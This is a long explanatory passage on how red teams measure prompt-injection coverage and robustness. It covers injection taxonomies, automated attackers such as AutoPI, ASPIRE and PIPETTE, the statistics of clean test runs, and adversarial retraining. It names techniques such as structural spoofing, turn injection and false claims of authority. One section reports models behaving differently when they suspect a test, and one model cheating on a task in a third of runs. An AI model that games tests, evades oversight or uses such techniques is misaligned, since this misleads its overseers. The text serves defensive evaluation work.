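The number of techniques tried reflects the red team's effort, much of which its instructions had already determined. The number that worked also depends on how vulnerable the assistant is. Technique coverage, the share of listed techniques for which the team found at least one successful attack, is 4 out of 34, or 12%. High coverage would mean that the team was effective and the assistant was vulnerable. Low coverage may mean that the assistant resisted the attacks or that the team didn't try them. In this case, eight techniques failed and the team never used the other 22, which readers couldn't tell from the 12% alone.

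An attack that never reached the model should not count as tried.

### Checklists

Teams often start from a published list. The best known is the Top 10 for LLM Applications from OWASP, a software security non-profit. Its third version came out on 4 August 2026. The list ranks prompt injection first, followed by leaks of sensitive information and excessive agency, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. The other seven, ranked lower, are supply chain risks, poisoned data or models, unbounded consumption, misinformation, exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, and careless handling of the model's output. Security teams use the list as a coverage checklist for red teaming, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. MITRE ATLAS, a larger catalogue from an American non-profit, groups attack techniques by the tactic each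 one serves, such as stealing data.

The team decides whether each entry applies to the email assistant and records a test. This is a good way to catch omissions. For example, a team focused on stolen contracts could easily forget unbounded consumption, in which somebody runs up the company's computing bill.

A tick can hide a very shallow test, though. One hostile email in English, sent once, would be enough to tick prompt injection. The same problem affects more formal measures. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, define coverage over *k* categories of threat as

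coverage = (1 / *k*) Σⱼ **1**[maxₚ *V*ⱼ(*p*) > *τ*ⱼ],

where *V*ⱼ(*p*) scores how badly prompt *p* made the model fail in category *j*, *τ*ⱼ is the threshold for a finding, and the bracket equals 1 if any prompt passed it and 0 otherwise. Their automated method found 47 vulnerabilities in GPT-OSS-20B, compared with 12 for human experts under the same query budget, and it covered all six categories. But the formula would also give 100% if 42 of the 47 were in one category and each of the others had one.

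A measure of evenness would expose such a lopsided result. He, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *ASPIRE*, which presents an automated red-teaming system from Google, use

evenness = −(Σⱼ *p*ⱼ ln *p*ⱼ) / ln *k*,

where *p*ⱼ is the share of findings in category *j*. It equals 1 when the findings are spread equally and approaches 0 when nearly all are in one category. The lopsided case scores 0.28. When He and colleagues ran their system with two different attacking models, the evenness of the harmful consequences was 0.90 with Gemini 3.7 Flash and 0.59 with the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which kept producing a narrower range of harms.

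### Too many combinations

Even a thorough test of each list can miss failures that need two things at once, as with the Valencian requests that succeeded only when they were in an image. With 20 languages, 4 input forms, 6 entry points and 34 techniques, there are

20 × 4 × 6 × 34 = 16,320 combinations.

Testing every combination for each of the eight harms would take 130,560 tests, before any repeats. Some combinations are impossible (an email's subject line can't hold a recording, for example), but removing these still leaves far too many for most teams to test.

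Software testers often settle for pairwise testing, in which every value on one list appears at least once with every value on each of the other lists. The two longest lists here, languages and techniques, form 20 × 34 = 680 pairs. Each test can include only one of these pairs, so the team needs at least 680 tests. That number is enough if the team varies the forms and entry points systematically.

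Each language would then appear with each input form in eight or nine tests on average, so the set would include several Valencian images. But each language would be combined with each technique only once, using a single form and a single entry point. The assistant might fail only when a Yoruba instruction in a shared file imitates a system message. There are 4,080 combinations of language, entry point and technique, and 680 tests can include at most a sixth of them. If the failure also requires the file to be a scanned image, the chance that the set includes it is 1 in 24, and even then the attack might fail by chance on its single attempt.

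The team therefore has to choose where to test more deeply. The user population is a sensible guide for failures that arise from users' own requests. If most of the staff write in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, those languages should get more tests than the other 17. The user population is a poorer guide for indirect prompt injection, because an outside attacker can write in whichever language works best, including one that nobody at the company speaks.

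Severity is a better guide there. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* points out that prompt injection has topped OWASP's list again despite relatively few recorded incidents. A team that went by past incidents alone might therefore give it too little attention. In the announcement from OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, a backer of the project, names excessive agency as the risk on which expert judgement and incident data agree most clearly. He advises limiting what a fooled agent can reach. This suggests prioritising tests of entry points that an attacker can use to trigger the send function over tests of those that can only spoil a summary.

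The team could run the 680 pairwise tests and then test every combination for the three main languages, with the contract leak as the goal. The second step adds 3 × 4 × 6 × 34 = 2,448 tests, for a total of about 3,100. This plan would still miss many three-way failures in the other languages.

### A map of injection techniques

The figure of 34 techniques comes from PIAtlas, a taxonomy of prompt injection that Damianakis and Psounis (2026) present in *SoK*. It classifies what an attacker can change in the hostile text to make a model comply while keeping the request itself the same. For example, the request might be for an email assistant to send meeting notes to an outside address. Damianakis and Psounis identify six parts of the text that can change and make each one a class. They divide the classes into techniques and the techniques into 131 sub-techniques, and they later added one more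 sub-technique.

They then used a language model to label 4,663 attack templates from 13 benchmarks and 4,000 from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant and could adapt to its defences. A template can belong to several classes, so the columns of percentages add up to more than 100:

| Class | What the attacker changes | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Benchmarks | LLMail-Inject |
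|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | 7 | 26 | 99% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | Where the text seems to come from | 5 | 14 | 35% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | How readable the text is to a filter | 8 | 29 | 5% | 69% |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | 7 | 32 | 29% | 67% |
| Scenario framing | The situation or role | 4 | 13 | 14% | 4% |
| Output coercion | The form of the reply | 3 | 18 | 8% | 12% |

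People facing a live defence disguised their text far more often than benchmark designers did. The last column covers only one competition, in which about 2% of distinct submissions succeeded, so it shows what attackers tried rather than what worked. Obfuscation may also have been popular because the defences included filters. AgentDojo's own attack templates use four of the six classes, omitting scenario framing and output coercion, and InjecAgent's use two, so a good score against those templates is no evidence about the missing classes.

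The general checklists have similar gaps. Of 29 earlier schemes that Damianakis and Psounis compare in detail, only eight have a category for structural spoofing. The eight include MITRE ATLAS but not OWASP's entry on prompt injection, which divides attacks mainly by how they arrive, spread and are encoded.

### Breaking more scenarios or finding more ways in

In *AUTOPI*, published in November 2026, the same researchers (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) describe an automated attacker that works through the taxonomy. It receives one scenario at a time, with the user's task and the attacker's goal. It can begin with a fixed attack from the benchmark. A language model then writes one new attack for each of the 132 sub-techniques. If an attack fails, the same model, acting as a judge, reads the record of what the agent did and diagnoses why. The attacker then writes up to three variations using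 the same sub-technique. The search stops at the first success, after at most 1 + 132 + 3 × 132 = 529 attempts per scenario.

AutoPI can also skip the taxonomy and spend all its attempts rewriting the benchmark's attack. On AgentDojo, with the open model Qwen3.6-35B as the target, the two strategies gave very different results for the same budget of 529 attempts:

| Strategy | Scenarios broken | Techniques among the successes |
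|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the benchmark's attack | 67.0% | 20 of 34 |
| Work through the taxonomy | 42.9% | 31 of 34 |

The rewriting strategy found all 20 of its techniques within 100 attempts, then kept breaking scenarios with the same techniques. In 99% of its successes, it kept at least one technique from the original attack. The taxonomy search had found 24 techniques by attempt 100 and continued to find new ones.

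Rewriting an existing attack better shows an owner how often a persistent attacker would get through. The taxonomy search is more useful for finding what needs repair and for supplying training examples, which are less useful when they repeat one idea. Rewriting also needs a good attack to start from. AgentDojo's attack, used unchanged, succeeded in none of the 41 scenarios from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. Rewritten versions succeeded in 12 within 529 attempts, and the taxonomy search succeeded in 14.

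Other attackers also rely on a narrow set of techniques. Climbing the Hill, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning, was the most successful attacker in the comparison, breaking 84.1% of the AgentDojo scenarios with the same amount of compute as the others. Yet its successes in a longer run used only 21 techniques, and more than 99% of those successes included a claim of authority.

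ASPIRE provides a second example with a different unit. It chooses its own goals and user requests, and He and colleagues count a vulnerability as a distinct combination of harmful consequence, injection method and place where the hostile text appears. One part of the system, the Explore expert, looks for new combinations, while the Exploit expert repeats and repairs promising ones. They tested each part alone in AgentDojo's simulated workplaces, against an agent running on Gemini 3.7 Flash:

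| Version | Successful tests | Distinct vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Explore only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

By success rate alone, the Exploit expert looks better than the Explore expert, but it found less than a third as many vulnerabilities. The version that used both experts did best on each measure, but it may also have run more tests, because each expert could propose up to eight per round.

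The choice of measure can change which defence looks best. He et al. report that a filter called PI-Guard lowered ASPIRE's success rate the most, from 52.4% to 42.0%, while MELON, another defence, lowered it only to 51.0%. But MELON removed more of the distinct vulnerabilities, 18.8% compared with 12.5% for PI-Guard, according to figures that Damianakis and Psounis cite from the same work. None of the three defences tested reduced the number of injection methods that worked.

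### The weakest class

Coverage matters for security because an attacker needs only one technique that works. Let *R*꜀ be the share of scenarios that survive the best available attack from class *c*. If a red team tests only the classes in a set *S*, out of a full set *C*, then

min over *S* of *R*꜀ ≥ min over *C* of *R*꜀.

Leaving out attack classes can make the application look more robust than it is, but never less. Suppose 90% of scenarios survive structural spoofing, 85% survive social engineering and 40% survive scenario framing. A team that skipped scenario framing would report 85% instead of 40%.

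Damianakis and Psounis illustrate the point with results for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which they take from *Gemini 4 Argon*, a safety and security report Google published in October 2026. In a set of tool-use scenarios, 60% survived 150 attempts by a general adaptive attacker, but only 36% survived when the attacker had to use turn injection, a form of structural spoofing. The general attacker was apparently free to use turn injection too, so one would expect it to do at least as well. It evidently spent too many of its attempts on other techniques. A broad search can therefore leave an available technique largely untested, so a red team should give each major class of attack its own budget of attempts.

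Robustness is at most the survival rate for the weakest class tested, and it may be lower because different techniques may break different scenarios. With turn injection, 36% of scenarios survived. If another technique broke half of those, only 18% would survive an attacker who used both. The 36% also comes from one technique, and another could break more scenarios on its own.

### What the coverage figure depends on

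The same AutoPI run covers 100%, 91% or 59% of PIAtlas, depending on whether one counts classes (6 of 6), techniques (31 of 34) or sub-techniques (78 of 132). None of these is the correct figure, because the categories are partly a matter of choice. Damianakis and Psounis describe the six classes as an approximation and accept that one could reasonably merge social engineering with scenario framing. Coverage percentages are comparable only if they use the same version of the same list, at the same level and against the same target. The same search covered only 9 of the 34 techniques on Claude Haiku 5.5, which is much harder to break than Qwen3.6-35B.

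AutoPI also has an advantage in this comparison because it writes its attacks from the same list used to measure its coverage. When the AutoPI paper compared 98 successes from each attacker, AutoPI still covered the most techniques, but its lead over the best rival, PIMiner, shrank to 22.9 against 20.4. The paper also measured variety without the taxonomy, by the distances between texts, as Tava did, using two different programs. By one, AutoPI's attacks were about as varied as PIMiner's, and by the other PIMiner's were more varied. AutoPI led on both when the paper left out the scenarios that the benchmark's fixed attack could already break. The evidence that AutoPI finds more listed techniques is therefore stronger than the evidence that its attacks are more varied in general.

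The labels are another source of error. Three calls to Claude Opus 5.5 label each successful attack, and a technique counts if at least two of them assign it. In a check on 64 texts, about 11% of the sub-techniques that a single call assigned were wrong. Voting should remove some of these errors, but not those that the calls share. A single wrong label can add a technique to the coverage count, whereas a few wrong labels hardly change a success rate based on hundreds of scenarios. A person should at least read the attack behind any technique that has only one success.

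A correct label shows that an attack contains a technique, but not that the technique made the attack work. PIMiner's attacks in the Arena scenarios combined about five techniques each, while AutoPI's used fewer than two. With eight successes each, PIMiner was credited with 16.9 techniques and AutoPI with 8.8, but some of PIMiner's may have contributed nothing. A red team could check whether a technique mattered by removing it from the text and rerunning the attack.

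A team should count the techniques that appear in its attacks, because counting its instructions to the attacker would overstate what it tried. Among the successful attacks that AutoPI wrote for a particular sub-technique, 78% used the requested broader technique. In the Arena scenarios, the model writing the attacks produced nothing usable in 24% of the taxonomy attempts, partly because it refused some goals.

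The most serious limit is that nobody can count the techniques missing from the list. If there were ten more uncatalogued techniques, AutoPI's 31 out of 34 would be 31 out of 44, or 70%. PIAtlas adds a new class only after it has appeared in at least three independent public sources or incidents, so it will lag behind inventive attackers. Companies can keep more current lists of their own. Google, for instance, catalogues new attacks on its Workspace products from internal and external programmes.

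PIAtlas also deliberately leaves out how the hostile text reaches the model and what happens to the reply. EchoLeak depended heavily on both, so a team could cover all 34 techniques and still miss a flaw like it. Lists of entry points have gaps too. In one ASPIRE test, the hostile text was in the title of a Slack channel with no messages in it, and the agent still invited outsiders to the workspace. A checklist with a single line for Slack messages would not have prompted anyone to test a channel title.

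ASPIRE outputs a map that marks each combination as confirmed, partial, failed or untested. He and colleagues do not treat a failed attempt as proof of security. The email assistant's team could use the same four labels and add a row for successful attacks that fit no listed technique. If attacks accumulate in that row, the list needs revising.

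## What a test without failures proves

Parts of such a map will show many attacks, none of them successful. Suppose the team sends the email assistant 520 attacks and the contract never leaves the company. The assistant's measured failure rate is 0%, but its true rate may well be higher. An assistant that fails once in a thousand attacks would, more often than not, get through 520 without a failure.

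### The highest rate that fits a clean run

If every attack has the same probability *p* of working and the attacks are independent, the chance that *n* attacks all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance has dropped to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − ⁿ√0.05.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. That makes *np* about −ln 0.05, or 2.996, which gives a simple approximation:

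upper bound ≈ 3 / *n*.

For 520 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.57%, or about one failure in 174 attacks. The bound is much higher for small tests. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a paper on automated evaluation, found no false positives among 20 components and reported an upper limit of 13.9% on the false positive rate, which it compared with a tolerance of 20% fixed in advance.

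The 95% means that if the true failure rate were at the bound or higher, a test with no failures would happen at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound. That probability also depends on what the team had reason to believe before the test.

To rule out a failure rate of 1% with 95% confidence, the team needs ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1 trials, rounded up to 299, with no failures. That is feasible for one kind of attack, but testing all 16,320 combinations of language, input form, entry point and technique this way would take about 4.9 million trials for a single harm. Even then, if every combination failed 1% of the time, about 800 of them would show no failures by chance.

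The team could instead draw 299 attacks at random from all the combinations. If none caused a failure, the team could infer that the average failure rate is below 1%, but about 160 combinations could still fail every time if the thousands of others never did.

### How far a clean run should change an opinion

The bound gives the range of rates that fit the result, but the owner has to decide whether the assistant is safe enough to release. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, treats this as a choice between two hypotheses, one in which the system fails too often and one in which its failure rate is acceptable. The likelihood ratio compares how well each of them predicts the result:

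likelihood ratio = P(result if unsafe) / P(result if acceptable).

Multiplying the odds that the system is unsafe by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 changes nothing, and a ratio near zero is strong evidence that the system is acceptable. For a clean run of *n* independent trials, with a failure rate of *p*ᵤ if the system is unsafe and *p*ₐ if it is acceptable, the ratio is

[(1 − *p*ᵤ) / (1 − *p*ₐ)]ⁿ.

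Kaur's main example uses 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, and compares failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. The unsafe system would produce a clean run 59.4% of the time and the acceptable one 77.1% of the time, so the ratio is 0.77. An owner who began with even odds would now put the chance that the system is unsafe at 44%, which is hardly worth the cost of the test. The same 520 prompts are much more informative about common failures:

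| Failure rates compared | Clean run if unsafe | Clean run if acceptable | Likelihood ratio | A 50% chance of being unsafe becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.5% | 7.4% | 0.07 | 7% |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 59.4% | 77.1% | 0.77 | 44% |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 94.9% | 97.4% | 0.97 | 49% |

A system that fails 1% of the time should fail about five times in 520 trials, so a run with no failures would be surprising. But a run with no failures would be expected both from a system that fails 0.01% of the time and from one that never fails.

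The ratio depends on which two failure rates the team compares. Kaur always sets one at half the other, which is a demanding comparison because two such systems are hard to tell apart. But comparing a 0.1% failure rate with a rate of zero would only lower the ratio from 0.77 to 0.59, so the evidence about rare failures would still be weak.

How low the ratio needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who initially thinks a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and that releasing an unsafe system would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The regulator should approve the release only if the ratio is 0.01 or lower. Reaching that ratio takes 915 clean trials to distinguish a 1% failure rate from 0.5%, 9,204 to distinguish 0.1% from 0.05%, and 92,097 to distinguish 0.01% from 0.005%. The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur reviews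 has 2,100 prompts.

Kaur assumes that nobody could run more than 100,000 independent trials. Even that many trials without a failure can't halve the odds that the model is unsafe if the unsafe failure rate is below about 0.0014%. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger is this rare, and acknowledges that nobody has good estimates of how rare most dangers are. For harms that might be this rare, such as help with biological weapons, Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence instead of larger test sets.

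Kaur also claims that a clean run can be stronger evidence than a single failure. With 520 prompts and one failure rate half the other, this holds when the higher rate is above about 0.13%. At rates of 1% and 0.5%, even one failure in 520 favours the safer system, though less strongly than a clean run, because both systems would be expected to fail more often than that. The claim doesn't apply if the owner wants to know whether the contract can leak at all, since one reproducible leak proves that it can, while a clean run can't rule it out.

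Showing that one version is safer than another takes even more trials. Kaur calculates that a test needs about 3,700 prompts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. With 520 prompts, the chance is 23%.

### Attackers who adapt

An adaptive attacker may find in a day what thousands of fixed prompts would miss. Kaur extends the likelihood ratio to such attackers by replacing the failure rates with the attacker's chances of success. If the attacker would break an unsafe system with probability *q*ᵤ and an acceptable one with probability *q*ₐ, then *n* independent campaigns that all fail give a ratio of

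[(1 − *q*ᵤ) / (1 − *q*ₐ)]ⁿ.

Kaur's example assumes, for illustration, that a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If one campaign fails to break a system, the likelihood ratio of unsafe to acceptable is 0.1 / 0.9 = 0.11, which lowers a 50% probability that the system is unsafe to 10%. With fixed prompts, it would take about 4,400 trials without a failure to get equally strong evidence that a system's failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%.

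If the campaign instead breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 85% of acceptable ones, a failed campaign gives a ratio of 0.1 / 0.15 = 0.67. Five failures in a row give a combined ratio of 0.13, which is still slightly weaker evidence than one failure of the more selective campaign. Both campaigns have the same success rate against unsafe systems, so the owner could not tell them apart if the red team advertised only its 90% ASR per campaign.

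Five failed attacks in a row should also make the team suspicious. At the assumed rates, this would happen about once in 100,000 times with an unsafe system and once in 13,000 with an acceptable one. A likelihood ratio only compares these two explanations. When the result is this unlikely under both, the assumed rates are probably wrong, or the attacks never reached the model.

A campaign counts as one trial however many messages it contains. If an expert sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply, Kaur thinks the most likely misuse of the method is to count them as 100 trials instead of one. An independent repeat needs a different attacker, or at least a fresh start that carries nothing over from the earlier campaign.

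To estimate *q*ᵤ, the red team can attack a system that it knows to be unsafe, which Kaur calls a positive control. For the email assistant, this could be an old release with a known leak. Even if nine of ten campaigns succeeded, the true success rate might be as low as 56%, and a failed campaign against the real product would then give a ratio of about 0.5 instead of 0.11. An old and obvious leak may also be much easier to find than a flaw like EchoLeak, so the control can make the red team look better than it is. Measuring *q*ₐ is even harder because the team would need a system that it already knows to be acceptable.

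When an attack takes several steps, it can be hard to estimate the risk of the whole attack from tests of each step, even when the agent fails them all. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, study tests that start an agent from a prepared state at each step of a dangerous task to check whether it could complete the whole task. In one example, the task has four steps and the agent fails all ten attempts at each. If every failure in use sends the agent back to the beginning, these results show with 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the task stays at or below 1% over at least 169 attempts. If it keeps the steps it has completed, they show this for only 10 attempts.

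The same problem could arise with an attack on the email assistant. If the assistant has long-term memory, an attacker who plants text in it can come back the next day and try the following step. The calculation also assumes that no step is easier in use than it was in the test, which the test doesn't check.

### Reworded attacks

All these formulas assume the trials are independent, but red teams often produce attacks by rewording a few ideas. If the 520 attacks were ten versions each of 52 ideas, and all versions of an idea always succeeded or failed together, the team would have only 52 independent trials. The upper bound would rise from 0.57% to 5.6%.

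Most cases fall somewhere in between. If each group has *m* versions and the correlation between results in the same group is *ρ*, a standard approximation for the number of independent trials is

effective trials = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*].

With ten versions and a correlation of 0.1, the 520 attacks are equivalent to about 274 independent attacks, and the bound is roughly 1.1%. Kaur warns that this is only an approximation and recommends also calculating the bound with a model that includes the correlation directly.

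The loss can be large. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery in Google's Gemini models, collected 8,830 responses by giving the same 350 prompts to several models under different conditions. Responses to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.171, so the full set was equivalent to only about 1,716 independent responses. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) avoids the problem by treating a prompt, its rewordings and all the replies to them as one unit. In one of its measurements, counting every reply separately would have inflated the sample size more than a hundredfold.

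After a run in which no attack works, the team can't estimate *ρ* from its own results, because they are all the same. It has to take a value from an earlier test in which some attacks worked, or assume the worst and count each idea once. The second choice is safer for a small test and gives the team a reason to spend its budget on new ideas instead of more versions of old ones.

Different attacks can also affect one another. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) points out that earlier responses can influence later ones, and that requests may share a user, a cache or a set of retrieved documents. If the email assistant kept the first hostile message in memory and refused more readily afterwards, the next 519 would be tested against a better-defended assistant than the one a new customer gets. The team should therefore reset the mailbox and the memory between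 trials, and record the order of the attacks.

Companies often publish too little for readers to make these corrections. Kaur describes Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reports that four of 328 prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card omits how many were harmful. Readers can calculate that the rate per prompt was probably between 0.33% and 3.09%, but not the rate per response, which matters more to users. In a preliminary review of nine such documents from AI companies, Kaur found only one result with both an exact count of failures and an exact number of trials, and none that reported how far the trials depended on each other.

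### Tests that do not resemble use

A test without failures puts an upper bound on the failure rate only for attacks like those in the test. If all 520 attacks arrived by email, the assistant could still fail every time the hostile text came in a shared file. Testing more emails without a failure would lower the bound but would not reveal this weakness.

Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real questions from users of a chatbot website. By two measures, prompts within the test sets were more than three times as similar to each other as they were to the real questions. This evidence is weaker than it may appear, because the real questions come from ordinary use and attacks are supposed to look different. Kaur accepts this and says no large public collection of real attacks exists for comparison.

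To find failures in ordinary use, a company can test on what its users have written. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* uses real conversations with a recent model, with identifying details removed, to simulate how a new model would behave after release. The email assistant's owner could do something similar with old requests, if the staff agreed.

Replaying past requests is less useful for testing against indirect prompt injection. Most of those requests are harmless, and an outside attacker will look for inputs that the new version handles badly, including ones nobody has sent before. A collection of real attacks would help the team choose better tests, but a test with no failures would still only show how the new version handles past attacks.

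### When the model suspects a test

A model may also behave differently because it suspects a test. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Monitoring a product in real use could reveal such differences, but this may be getting harder. In pre-release testing, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that several of the properties that let monitors catch an AI system's misbehaviour are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

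The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes between a model noticing a test and acting differently because of it. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, a grader judged that in 43% of transcripts the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice. The post criticises Anthropic for publishing very little about how large the effect was, or whether it made the model look better or worse.

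*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task designed to tempt it. Adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut this to 7%. The same line made little difference for the earlier Fable 5.1 (57% without it, 53% with it). The author calls the work very tentative, and the line was tested on a single artificial task.

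Models can also do worse in safety tests than in similar situations from real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found this for all six models they compared, in situations where an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed its results substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects. This is compatible with the Fable result, because the line added there also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

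Some successful attacks in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena included the claim that the model was in a simulation, so a model may sometimes be easier to attack when it treats its situation as unreal. A red team therefore can't assume that a product always looks safer when its model treats the situation as a test.

Running more trials does not solve this problem. If the assistant recognises the test mailbox and becomes more cautious, all 520 attacks measure its cautious behaviour, and another thousand would provide almost no information about how it behaves with real mail. The positive control has a similar weakness, because a team that can break an older model that never recognises tests may have less success with a newer one that does.

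The team can run the same attacks in a realistic mailbox and in one labelled as a test of resistance to hostile email. Different results would show that the label affects the model's behaviour. If the results are the same, the model may have ignored the label or detected that both mailboxes were tests.

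## Fixing what was found and testing again

Suppose one of the red team's attacks gets the contract out of the email assistant. The team first has to reproduce it, because an attack on a language model may work on one run and fail on the next. If an attack succeeds 20% of the time, an engineer who tries it three times will see only failures about half the time, and may dismiss the report as a false alarm. Fourteen tries give a 95% chance of at least one success. The report should therefore include the full mailbox, the settings, the number of runs, and how many succeeded.

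The team should also find out which parts of the attack matter. If the model still leaks the contract after the team deletes a fake system message from the hostile email, a fix for fake system messages won't stop this attack.

The severity of a finding depends on what the attacker gains, what access the attack needs and how often it works. For example, a leak that any stranger can cause with one email is urgent, even if it happens in only one run in five. An attack that needs a colleague's account and only garbles a summary can probably wait.

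### Three places to make a repair

The owner can change the model, add filters around it, or restrict what the application can do.

Changing the model usually means adversarial training, which uses attacks as training examples so that the model learns to resist them. A company that rents its model normally has to leave this to the supplier. A filter checks the text going into the model, or the action the model proposes, and blocks whatever looks hostile. A restriction outside the model applies whatever the model outputs. For example, the send function could block attachments to anyone the user has not named.

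### What retraining did for GPT-5.6

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, partly on attacks from its attacking model, GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues report three main results for indirect prompt injection that look quite different from each other.

In one test, researchers replayed the attacks that people had written for the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. GPT-5.6 resisted all of them. One attack was initially graded as a success, but a person checked it and found a grading error. In another test, GPT-Red created new attacks for a copy of the same competition scenarios, practising on GPT-5.6 as it went. Its attack success rate, averaged over attempts, was below 4%. The last group of tests used attacks and tasks held out of training, and GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks, depending on the test.

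The replayed attacks were static ones that people wrote in 2025 for older models. GPT-Red could revise its attacks, which probably explains why it had some success in the same scenarios.

Wallace and colleagues deliberately made the held-out tests harder. For one test, they measured how often each of GPT-Red's attacks worked on a defending model, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half, and kept the stronger half for the test. A typical attack would succeed less often than these stronger ones. For other tests, they held out entire datasets, and they excluded agentic coding from training. Wrong labels and ambiguous cases also kept some scores below 100%.

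An owner can use the replay to check that last year's attacks no longer work, but the other two results are better evidence about new ones. The figure below 4%, however, comes from a test in which the attacker, GPT-Red, had also supplied training data for GPT-5.6, so a different attacker might find weaknesses that GPT-Red misses. The figure is also an average over attempts, and on Anthropic's benchmark an attacker did far better against GPT-5.6 Sol with 15 attempts than with one. On the other hand, OpenAI ran its test without the product's other safeguards, and those would make a real attack harder.

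The largest reported gain was against attacks in which GPT-Red imitated the model's own reasoning. In tests of direct prompt injection, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%.

### When more attacks do not make a better repair

Retraining depends on the collection of attacks, and a bigger collection is not always better. He, Wang and colleagues (2026; not the He behind ASPIRE) tested this in *PIPETTE* with two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which both train an attacking model by reinforcement learning. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, PISmith broke 68.75% of 560 practice tasks and found 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and found 4,282.

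They then retrained Qwen3-4B on each collection and attacked both retrained models with three methods that had not been used in training. One was static, and the other two revised their attacks over about 250 attempts per case. The test used 40 cases from AgentDojo, ten from each workplace. For each model, He and colleagues report the attack success rate (ASR) per case of whichever method did best.

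The model trained on PISmith's larger collection had a worst-case ASR of 47.5%, compared with 27.5% for the one trained on RL-Hammer's. He and colleagues repeated the comparison with Llama 3.1 8B, and with supervised training, in which the model learns to copy recorded correct actions. The last column is for attacks from their own system, PIPETTE:

| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
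|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four rows. But as Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, 47.5% and 27.5% are 19 and 11 cases out of 40. In the other rows, the two collections differ by one or two cases. A simple test that treats the 19 and the 11 as independent results gives p ≈ 0.06, so even the largest gap could be chance. The cases were also unusually hard, because He and colleagues chose ones where static attacks had already beaten the original Qwen3-4B. The results are stronger evidence that PISmith's extra attacks brought no clear benefit than that they did harm.

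The proposed explanation is that an attack tool finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, and keeps reusing it. Both tools try to encourage variety, but they measure it by the wording. RL-Hammer's developers found that their tool could satisfy the measure by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. Tava's measure, which compares whole texts, could have the same flaw. Training on thousands of attacks that differ only in wording may fix one weakness and leave others open.

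He et al. checked this explanation by having a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent. An algorithm reduced the descriptions to 32 recurring strategies, and another model scored from 0 to 1 how well these strategies explained attacks from a method the tools had not used. If a tool kept discovering new strategies, the score should have risen as its collection grew. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stalled or drifted down after the early rounds. He et al. have not compared the model's scores with human judgements, and they do not claim that narrow collections explain the whole difference.

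### PIPETTE's remedy

PIPETTE changes both the attacker's training and the defender's. The attacker receives an extra reward for new strategies:

coverage reward = *s* × (1 − *E*),

where *s* is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails, and *E* is the score for how well known strategies explain it. A successful attack that repeats a known trick earns almost no extra reward, and nonsense that fails earns none. The system updates its list of strategies every 25 training steps and keeps the old ones, so the attacker can't profit by going back to them.

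PIPETTE's attacker reached a score of about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B, and training on its attacks gave the lowest attack success rate in every row of the table. The attacker also found more attacks than either rival, 8,299 on Qwen3-4B, so the experiment can't fully separate the benefit of more varied attacks from the benefit of having more of them.

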